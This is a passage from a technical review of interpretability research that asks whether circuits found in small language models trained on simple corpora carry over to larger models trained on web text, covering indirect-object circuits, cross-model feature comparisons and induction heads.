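The text about the scholar is harder for a child to read but easier for a model to predict, because "itinerant" is always followed by "scholar". No word repeats in the text about the dog, so the earlier sentences contain no pattern that would help a model predict the later ones.

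The real corpora show the same split between readability and diversity:

| Corpus | School grade | Different 4-grams | Approximate share of all 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 88 million | 10% |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 110 million | 11% |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 161 million | 16% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 574 million | 57% |

Even at eight tokens, more than 40% of the sequences in TinyStories repeat an earlier one. In FineWeb-Edu, about 5% do.

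Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared corpora of different quality by dividing the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text. This ratio was close to 1 for models trained on synthetic stories and much lower for those trained on web text. It fell as the number of different 3-grams rose.

This is good evidence against readability but weaker evidence for redundancy. Language models wrote one group of corpora from templates, and people wrote the other for the web. The two groups also differ in their range of topics and in how clean the text is. Within the synthetic group, the number of n-grams doesn't predict how fast a model learns. The adult stories have nearly 50% more n-grams than LlamaTales-Jr, yet the model learned them at least as quickly. A more direct test would vary only redundancy, for example by having Llama write the same number of stories from a handful of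 prompts or from millions.

The coherence was also limited to the kind of text a model had trained on. Models trained on adult stories did poorly with openings from LlamaTales-Jr. Coherence carried over to some extent only between TinyStories and LlamaTales-Jr, which came from almost the same prompts. Many of the three- to five-token sequences in the models' output didn't occur in the training text, so the models were recombining what they had seen rather than simply copying it, but only within a narrow range. A circuit that explains how a story model continues stories may therefore fail on other kinds of text. Researchers can check this by testing the circuit on openings from a second corpus.

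### The same content in plainer words

A story about a rabbit and a story about a wandering thief differ in subject as well as wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of simpler wording. Comparisons between existing corpora have the same flaw. Agrawal and Singh (2023) found that models trained on complex text such as Wikipedia did better than models trained on children's books, but Wikipedia also covers far more topics.

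In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) kept the content of the training text and changed only the wording. They had Llama 3.1 8B simplify 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu one paragraph at a time. Their example of the intended change turns "As the sunset cast its warm orange glow over Manila Bay" into "The sunset gave Manila Bay a warm, orange light". If a simplified paragraph was much shorter or longer than the original, they removed both. The simplified corpus has 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different words as the original.

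The simplified paragraphs match the content of the originals closely but not exactly. On an automatic measure of meaning, 79% of them scored as at least 80% similar to their originals. One simplified paragraph keeps a person's regret at not having objected to someone's comments, but omits the detail that the person is sitting in their office.

Velasco and Roque trained models of six sizes, from 28 to 500 million parameters, on each version. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose as the models got smaller, and it rose more on the original text. This suggests that small models work better with plain wording. But the comparison uses absolute differences, which tend to be larger for text that is harder to predict, even if the proportional change is the same.

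After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, models pretrained on simplified text scored almost as well as those pretrained on original text. The smallest models averaged 67.1% with simplified text and 67.4% with original text, and the largest averaged 70.8% and 71.2%. Models without pretraining averaged 61% to 63%, so pretraining on either version helped.

The differences appeared when the models took tests without further training:

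| Test | Original text, 256M model | Simplified text, 256M model | Sizes at which original text did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 72.4% | 72.5% | 3 of 6 |
| Grammar (supplement to BLiMP) | 62.6% | 63.7% | 0 of 6 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 56.2% | 55.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Keeping track of things in a text | 29.7% | 22.6% | 4 of 6 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 42.1% | 38.8% | 5 of 6 |
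| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 61.0% | 61.1% | 2 of 6 |

Models trained on simplified text matched or slightly outperformed those trained on the original text in grammar, but did slightly worse on world knowledge. The largest difference was in keeping track of things, where models trained on the original text scored 3 to 8 points higher at the four middle sizes. This ability matters for circuits because it requires a model to combine information from different places in a text. The simplification may have removed details like the office, which would give a model less to keep track of. However, Velasco and Roque seem to have pretrained each model only once, and at 500 million parameters both versions scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

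*Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) reports a similar pattern in matched small models trained on two corpora, one of them the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The training text affected what the models were relatively good at, rather than raising or lowering all their scores together.

### A language model that stops at Grade 5

The largest of these experiments examines the fifth kind of simplicity, a low conceptual level. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 88 billion tokens meant to contain only what American children learn up to Grade 5 (age ten or eleven). They trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on it. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes in the same way on unfiltered text from the same source, FineWeb-Edu.

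The first filtering stage dropped source pages on which more than 5% of the words were ones people typically learn after age twelve. Two classifiers then estimated the grade level of the remaining pages. Both were trained on a sample labelled by Google's Gemini, because labelling everything with Gemini would have cost about $46 million. The last stages removed pages with algebraic notation or terms typical of higher grades.

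On 460 passages from school materials, the filters let through nothing above Grade 5 and only about 35% of the passages at or below it. They let through 2.48% of a separate collection of 6,000 passages for older pupils, and only three of these contained ideas that were clearly too advanced. The elementary-school passages they rejected averaged 22 words per sentence, compared with 13 for those they kept. The corpus therefore has simpler syntax than elementary-school text in general, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of concepts from those of wording.

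The resulting model describes gravity as "the force that pulls everything down" and Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces", whereas the unfiltered model correctly describes the 1935 thought experiment. On science questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, the restricted model did much worse on those beyond the elementary curriculum than on those within it, while the unfiltered model did about equally well on both.

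The main test used mathematics problems matched to school standards. Problems from above Grade 5 were about as easy to read as the others (5.4 against 5.3 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale), so their wording can't explain why the restricted model failed on them. Up to Grade 5, the restricted 5-billion-parameter model did about as well as its unfiltered counterpart and largely solved the same problems. Above Grade 5, the gap widened gradually. More attempts didn't close it, and the gains had nearly stopped after about 100 attempts per problem.

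Li and colleagues then tried three ways of extending the model's abilities:

- **Scale.** Larger models did better up to Grade 5 and somewhat better in Grades 6 and 7, where many problems still resemble elementary arithmetic. At Grade 8, all three sizes scored close to zero.
- **Post-training.** They first trained the 5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions and reading questions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This helped with elementary problems but only slightly with harder ones, even when the reinforcement learning included harder problems. The unfiltered model gained considerably more on these.
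- **Examples in the prompt.** Three worked examples raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.8% up to Grade 5 and left it at about 6% beyond. Examples without the working made the model give much shorter answers, and accuracy on elementary problems fell to 9.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining text sets the limit and that these methods mostly work within it. For post-training, the evidence is narrower than that conclusion suggests. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly restricted the practice problems to ones the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This is a sensible way to save computing time, since a problem the model never solves provides no reward to learn from, but it gave the model little practice on the problems furthest beyond its reach. A longer programme that moved up grade by grade might do better. They also say that learning from examples may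 be weaker in a 5-billion-parameter model than in frontier systems.

The model also acquired skills in a different order from children. It was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. Training on text written for a ten-year-old doesn't give a model the abilities of a ten-year-old, and there is no reason to expect the model to use the same methods as one.

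### Separating the text from the size

When Eldan and Li compared neurons in a 1-million-parameter story model with neurons in GPT2-XL, both the text and the size were different. LittleLearner's design avoids this by training every size on both kinds of text. Let *A*(size, text) be a model's accuracy on some set of problems. The total difference between a small restricted model and a large unrestricted one then splits into two parts:

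$$A(5\text{B}, \text{all}) - A(0.6\text{B}, \text{K–5}) = \underbrace{[A(0.6\text{B}, \text{all}) - A(0.6\text{B}, \text{K–5})]}_{\text{effect of text}} + \underbrace{[A(5\text{B}, \text{all}) - A(0.6\text{B}, \text{all})]}_{\text{effect of size}}$$

Here "K–5" stands for the restricted text and "all" for the unfiltered text. The usual comparison gives only the left-hand side. Researchers also need the small model trained on unfiltered text to get the terms on the right. The large model trained on restricted text shows whether the text has the same effect at both sizes.

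In this experiment, the effect of restricting the training text depended on model size and task. On problems up to Grade 5, the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on restricted text beat its unfiltered counterpart, but this advantage had disappeared at 5 billion parameters. On Grade 8 problems, the restricted model was far behind at the largest size. An effect measured in one small model therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other sizes or tasks.

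Li and colleagues suggest that the small restricted model did better because algebra and calculus weren't competing for its limited capacity. When two models are trained on about the same number of tokens, the one trained only on elementary material also gets more of it, which could also explain the result. Either way, a small model trained on ordinary text may lack a mechanism that an equally small model trained on simple text has.

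The same reasoning applies to circuits, with a measure of circuit similarity replacing accuracy. If a circuit is found in a small model trained on stories but not in a large model trained on web text, it might depend on the stories, the model's size, or the combination of the two.

### Which circuits the text is likely to shape

Changing what is in a corpus can change which strategy a model ends up using. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing areas, by naming the country that appeared more often in its training data (France, which is wrong), or by always naming the country in a certain position in the question.

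In one experiment, models with 163 million parameters were trained on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of correct comparisons. All the models first tended to name the country that was more common in the text. With no comparisons, or with 0.01%, they ended up relying on position. With 0.1%, they relied on position for a time and then began to answer correctly, and with 1% they skipped the position stage. When the countries were about equally common in the text, the first phase was weaker and the models learned the task sooner.

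The phases also appeared in the same order in OLMo-2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some models and tasks lacked one or more of them. This is encouraging for small-model research, because the order found at 163 million parameters also appeared in a model 200 times larger. But Chan and colleagues inferred the strategies from the models' answers rather than by tracing circuits. Their result also makes the text premise harder to take for granted, since a change from 0.01% to 0.1% of the corpus was enough to change the final strategy.

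Simplified corpora can favour shortcuts in a similar way, by making them work more often. Suppose that a shortcut for choosing a verb form is right 90% of the time in ordinary text and 99% of the time in simple stories. A model that follows the shortcut, and can't tell when it will fail, can at best assign its choice a probability equal to the success rate *q*. Its average loss per verb is then

$$L(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

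The shortcut's loss per verb is 0.325 for ordinary text and 0.056 for the stories. A perfect rule would bring both to zero, so replacing the shortcut with one would reduce the loss per verb almost six times as much in ordinary text. Because a small model has limited capacity, it might well keep the shortcut if it trains only on the stories.

Children's stories give a model little evidence of subject-verb agreement because most are in the past tense, where "the dog ran" and "the dogs ran" use the same verb form. Apart from "was" and "were", a model trained on them learns agreement mainly from dialogue and the occasional present-tense story. Predicting names raises a similar problem. In TinyStories, "a little girl named" occurs in about one story in six, often right at the start. A model could often predict the next name correctly by copying the first one in the story, without working out who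 is doing what.

Finke and colleagues measured how formulaic the grammar is by listing the hundred most common sequences of six parts of speech in each corpus. Every story in TinyStories contained at least one of that corpus's sequences, compared with 89% in SimpleStories. Their one-layer TinyStories model learned some of the corpus's stock phrases, but many of the strongest links between tokens joined pieces of a single word in the models for both corpora. Circuits for tasks that arise in any text, like completing a word, probably depend less on the corpus than circuits for phrases and characters, though this is still a guess for anything more complicated than a direct link between two tokens.

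### Comparing circuits across corpora

A proper test of the text premise would train models of one size on original and simplified text, then look for the same circuit in both. The existing corpora allow three such comparisons, each of which changes a different combination of properties:

| Corpora | Vocabulary and syntax | Topics | Redundancy | Conceptual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaTales-Jr and LlamaTales-GRE | Very different | Stories in both | Similar | Somewhat different |
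| Original and simplified FineWeb-Edu | Different | Nearly the same | Somewhat different | Nearly the same |
| Unfiltered and elementary-school FineWeb-Edu | Different | Different | Unknown | Very different |

None of them varies redundancy alone, which may matter most for shortcuts. Researchers would have to build that comparison themselves.

The models should also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Finke and colleagues found that replacing the standard GPT-2 tokenizer with one designed for their stories raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100, so researchers could easily mistake a difference between tokenizers for an effect of the text. Velasco and Roque used the same tokenizer for both of their corpora, so their design is a good starting point.

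To study subject-verb agreement, a researcher could train five models on each version of the text from different random starts, then patch all ten using the same sentences, including ones like "The keys to the cabinet". The differences between models trained on the same text would show how much circuits vary by chance. If models trained on different texts differ no more than that, the text premise is reasonably safe for this circuit at this size. If the models trained on simplified text make the verb agree with the nearest noun while the others make it agree with the subject, the premise fails, even if all ten do equally well on ordinary sentences.

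Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Finke and colleagues came closest, but both of their corpora were simplified and they examined only direct links between tokens. Li and colleagues suggest studying how a model's internal representations change when it moves from whole numbers to fractions, but they haven't done so yet. The comparison would take little compute with small models. If each took 12 hours to train, as Finke and colleagues' models did, all ten would take five days on a single processor.

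## Circuits and features compared across models

Researchers have tested the size premise more directly than the text premise, by comparing circuits in models of different sizes. Others have compared individual neurons, features or whole layers, which covers more of each model but gives weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Strong and weak universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that different networks develop analogous features and circuits, an idea they called universality. As evidence, they reported that four image classifiers of different designs all had features that detect curves, and others that detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and warned that correlated features need not be the same. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.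 A better test would match features across several layers of several models, then check that similar weights connect them.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of universality. In the strong form, all models trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits, so researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features. In the weak form, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. The paper's experiments on toy networks that learned operations from group theory supported only the weak form.

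That may be enough for transfer, since a shared algorithm doesn't require the same heads.

### The circuit for "John gave a drink to"

The most thorough comparison across model sizes builds on *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name in 99.3% of such sentences. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

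The circuit finds the name that occurs only once:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by another route. They attend to the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have recorded which word came before.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this information from the second "John". They use it to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
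3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

Wang and colleagues checked parts of this account separately. They found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that the position has the greater effect. If the account is right, the model should also make more errors when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

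The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and reproduces 87% of the model's score. Some heads make the right answer less likely. Others are backups. Wang and colleagues discovered these when they disabled all the name-mover heads at once and the score fell by only 5%.

The circuit did worse on a stricter test, in which the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two scores should fall together. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score. The explanation also covers only attention heads, although the model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. So the identification premise is only partly supported, even in the model where researchers know this circuit best.

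Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. It too had a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

### The same task from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed this circuit through the Pythia models. They also studied three other tasks: subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For five model sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, they estimated the importance of every connection and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated this at many points in a training run of 300 billion tokens.

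The models learned each task after roughly the same amount of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most model sizes, and name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Larger models didn't always learn faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the name task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. The 70-million-parameter model never learned it.

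The year task also involves successor heads, which Gould and colleagues had described earlier. These heads respond to an item in a sequence by promoting the next one, such as "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday". Tigges and colleagues scored each head by the share of numbers, weekdays and months for which it promoted the correct successor more than any other item. Successor heads appeared at about the same time as induction heads. Their scores later declined, but performance on the year task didn't decline.

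This may be partly because heads can change function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 acquired it. One of the name-mover heads acquired its role after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. A list of heads made at one point in training can therefore be wrong at a later point, even for the same model.

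To find out whether the algorithm changed when the heads did, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step they could attribute to the expected kinds of head. They patched the heads that feed into a step and calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in R} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in A} |e_h|}$$

where *e<sub>h</sub>* is the effect of patching head *h*, *A* is the set of all heads that feed into the step, and *R* contains only those that pass a test for the expected behaviour. Suppose that the expected heads have a combined effect of 1.2 and all the others 0.8. The share is then 60%.

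In the four models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads swapped roles. The share was above 70% in every model for the last step, where heads act directly on the answer, and generally above 50% for the other two steps.

This is good evidence that the general approach still holds after a 17-fold increase in size, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm does, because each share covers only one step. In the worst case, if the shares multiply, only about 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 18% of the effect would run through the expected heads at all three steps. The real figure is probably higher. The method also can't show what the remaining heads are doing, so two models with the same shares could differ in everything outside them.

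However, the 160-million-parameter circuit had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads for that step, while the larger models had both. Pythia and GPT-2 small both contain copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small these heads suppress the correct name, while in the Pythia models they mostly suppress the repeated name, "John", and so help. A head can therefore behave in the same general way in two models but have opposite effects on a task. This is a problem for the role premise, since a test of the head's general behaviour wouldn't reveal the difference.

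Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.72 for both the name task and agreement, 0.9 for the year task, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only five model sizes, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance, so only the year result is convincing by itself, although all four are positive. Tigges and colleagues explain that more heads share the same role in larger models. A single important head in a small model may therefore correspond to a group of heads in a large one, and patching the large model one head at a time could miss them because each might contribute only a little.

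Tigges and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to all tasks and models. All four tasks are simple enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The models had only been pretrained, and they belong to one family with the same design and training data. The similar timing may partly come from the shared data, since every model saw the same patterns equally often.

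### Comparing numbers in different model families

A later study, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that changing the model family can matter more than changing the size. The researchers asked six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and all of them answered at least 98% correctly. They then swapped the two numbers to get a corrupted prompt and restored the output of one attention head at a time to see how much of the original answer came back.

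In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 stood out, one promoting "Yes" and the other "No". A head in layer 20 fed both, and they influenced different neurons. Adding or subtracting a direction taken from either head's output shifted the answer and often reversed it. The three other Qwen models had a similar arrangement, although two had one main head instead of two. Bhardia and colleagues found no such localised circuit in Llama 3 or Gemma 2, and concluded that these models spread the computation over many heads.

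Their own patching scores support this conclusion for Gemma but not clearly for Llama:

| Model | Strongest head | Second-strongest head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

(A score of 1 would mean that restoring the head brings back the whole original answer.)

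Llama's strongest head stands out at least as clearly as Qwen2.5-7B's. The main argument for treating Llama differently is when the answer becomes visible inside the model. Bhardia and colleagues plotted each layer's vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed before the important heads and separate after them. In Llama, they were already separate two layers earlier.

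That difference is suggestive, but the two directions of greatest variation may not include the one that carries the answer. A Qwen model could contain the answer earlier along a less prominent direction, and these plots wouldn't show it. Bhardia and colleagues also traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, because they saw no clear starting point in Llama or Gemma. They acknowledge that those two may have a circuit that their methods can't find. Finding a neat circuit in one family but not in another is therefore some, but not conclusive, evidence that the families use different mechanisms.

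### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

The design of attention heads may be one reason for differences between model families. Each head compares a query with the key at each position, and the strength of the match determines how much of that position's value the head copies. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values to save memory.

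Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, repeating patterns in random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each one, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance:

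| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated patterns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's text gives eight ablations instead of one.)

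The Qwen2.5 models needed far fewer ablations at every size. Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a circuit is. If so, most frontier models may be easier to analyse than their size suggests, since they share keys and values in some way.

The pattern across these six models is clear, but its cause is much less so. Venkatesh points out that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training methods, and that isolating the effect of attention would require models that differ only in attention.

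The counts may not be comparable either. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values. If an ablation removes a shared set of values, as it seems to here, it disables all seven heads. Six ablations could then disable 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. For names and facts, one ablation in Qwen2.5-7B would count as 7 heads, compared with 3 and 93 in Pythia-6.9B, so the gap would narrow but not always disappear.

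It is also unclear what the ablated heads do. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. All later layers depend on that layer, so damage there could ruin many unrelated tasks. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. A more informative control would test whether the first-layer head matters equally for an unrelated task, as Li and Subramani did for their circuits. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence of a bottleneck than of a compact circuit for names or facts.

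The study's results also differ from those of Tigges and colleagues, who found induction heads in Pythia-160M. Venkatesh found none that worked. Both may be right, because whether a head counts as an induction head can depend on whether it is scored by where it attends or by its effect. In Venkatesh's test, one head gave an average of 67% of its attention to the position an induction head should attend to, but the model still couldn't continue the pattern, and ablating heads made no difference.

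### Matching neurons and features

Circuit studies cover only a few tasks. Researchers can compare two models more broadly by running the same text through both and looking for neurons that respond to the same tokens. They usually measure the correlation between the neurons' activations, which is 1 if the activations always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a consistent match in the other models when compared on 100 million tokens. Most of the matching neurons had a clear interpretation.

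That result may not count against universality, even though these models had the same design, size and training text, because neurons may be the wrong unit to compare. Olah and colleagues described an image network that had a neuron for cars in one layer and, in the next, spread this feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Two models could contain the same feature but distribute it over their neurons differently, so that no single neuron in one would match a single neuron in the other.

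A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to get around this by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on several language models and paired the features whose activations correlated best. They then asked whether the paired features were also arranged in similar ways.

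Lan and colleagues found significant similarities between models. One of their measures was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps the main directions of variation in each set of vectors, then finds the combinations of directions in one set that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. The score is the average of these correlations. A high score means one set can be turned into the other fairly well by stretching and rotating it.

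This suggests that models share more features than neurons. However, the method first pairs the features that correlate best, so it provides little evidence about features found in only one model. A large model could contain a close match for every feature in a small one and many thousands of other features, some of which might take over the functions that the matched features perform in the small model.

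### Do large models converge on the same representations?

Another approach compares whole layers instead of individual features. Huh and colleagues (2024) used it to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected convergence even between models trained on text and models trained on images. If they are right, large models should resemble each other more than small models do.

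A standard measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose that *X* and *Y* contain the vectors that two models produce for the same *n* inputs, with one row per input and the average subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if inputs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating all of a model's vectors together doesn't change it.

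Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each input, it finds the *k* inputs with the most similar vectors in each model, then reports how much the two lists overlap. Suppose one model places three sentences at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. With *k* = 1, the overlap is complete because each sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both models, even though the distances differ.

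*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA tends to rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common, partly because of the width of the vectors. For random vectors with *d* entries, CKA over *n* inputs is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 entries and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. The effect is usually smaller for real vectors, which vary mostly along a few directions. The overlap between sets of *k* neighbours expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

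Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, and recalculated the score each time. They then set the zero point at the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25.

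Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

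Researchers disagree about how to read these results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it acknowledges that the measures are inconsistent with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues instead that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ both in what they compare and in how local the comparison is, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), correcting the best match over many layers can itself make the CKA trend disappear, so convergence on overall structure remains an open question.

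The dispute has limited bearing on the size premise. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models, which have much less in common than two language models trained on similar text. The finding that survives the correction also concerns which inputs a model represents as similar, and many different mechanisms could produce the same similarities.

### Why similar representations don't establish a shared computation

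As the agreement example showed, two models can store the same information and use it differently. Even if their vectors just before the verb were identical, so that the layer scored perfectly on every similarity measure, one model's later layers could make the verb agree with the subject while the other's made it agree with the nearest noun. Braun and colleagues (2025) proved that similarity of representation and similarity of function can be completely independent.

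In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such a gap in real models. They tested 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across pairs of models, the average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but produce answers differently.

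A classifier was trained to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would be right. When applied to another model, it was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed at most 5.5% of the models' answers. So the models shared a little information about whether they were right, but hardly used it.

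The gap in CKA is less conclusive than it looks. A model's last layers prepare scores for the tokens in its vocabulary, and vocabularies differ between families, so these layers would diverge somewhat even if the models reasoned the same way. The high scores in the early layers are also doubtful, because Usama and Chang used only 800 questions and most of these models have vectors with more than 800 entries. Models with random weights averaged 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. A high CKA in this setting is therefore poor evidence that the models learned the same thing.

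Patching is more informative than similarity scores because it tests how a model uses a representation. Tigges and colleagues used it on the circuit for names, so their study is better evidence for transfer than any similarity score.

Nearly all of these comparisons involve models trained on broad text, much of it from the web, so they test the premise about model size but not the one about training text. None of them shows that a model trained only on children's stories would develop the circuit for names rather than learn the shortcut of copying the first name in the story.

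A story model may also have too few layers for the circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-160M. Without duplicate-token heads, the route through that circuit uses four kinds of head in turn, from previous-token heads to name-mover heads, and each must be in a later layer than the one before. The smallest SimpleStories model has four layers. A model with one or two layers would have to solve the task another way.

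## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

Induction heads, which carry out one step of the circuit for names, can form in a model with only two layers. In 2021, researchers worked out how they operate in such a model, and within a few months they had reported heads with the same behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters. This is probably the strongest case of transfer in language models. Researchers disagree more about how much the heads contribute in larger models.

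### Matching and copying

Suppose that a model has read "Priya Nair phoned. Priya" and must predict the next token. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token and ignore the full stop.) An induction circuit arrives at "Nair" in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. The vector at "Nair" now also carries the information that "Priya" came just before.
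2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Priya" looks for a position marked with "Priya". It finds "Nair" and copies it into the prediction.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, derived this from the weights of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. In simplified form, with *x<sub>i</sub>* as the vector for the token at position *i*, the matching step gives position *j* a score and turns the scores into attention:

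$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W x_{j-1}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The matrix *W* makes the score high when its two tokens are the same. The previous-token head is the reason that the formula contains *x<sub>j−1</sub>* instead of *x<sub>j</sub>*. The copying step then changes the logits by

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} M x_j$$

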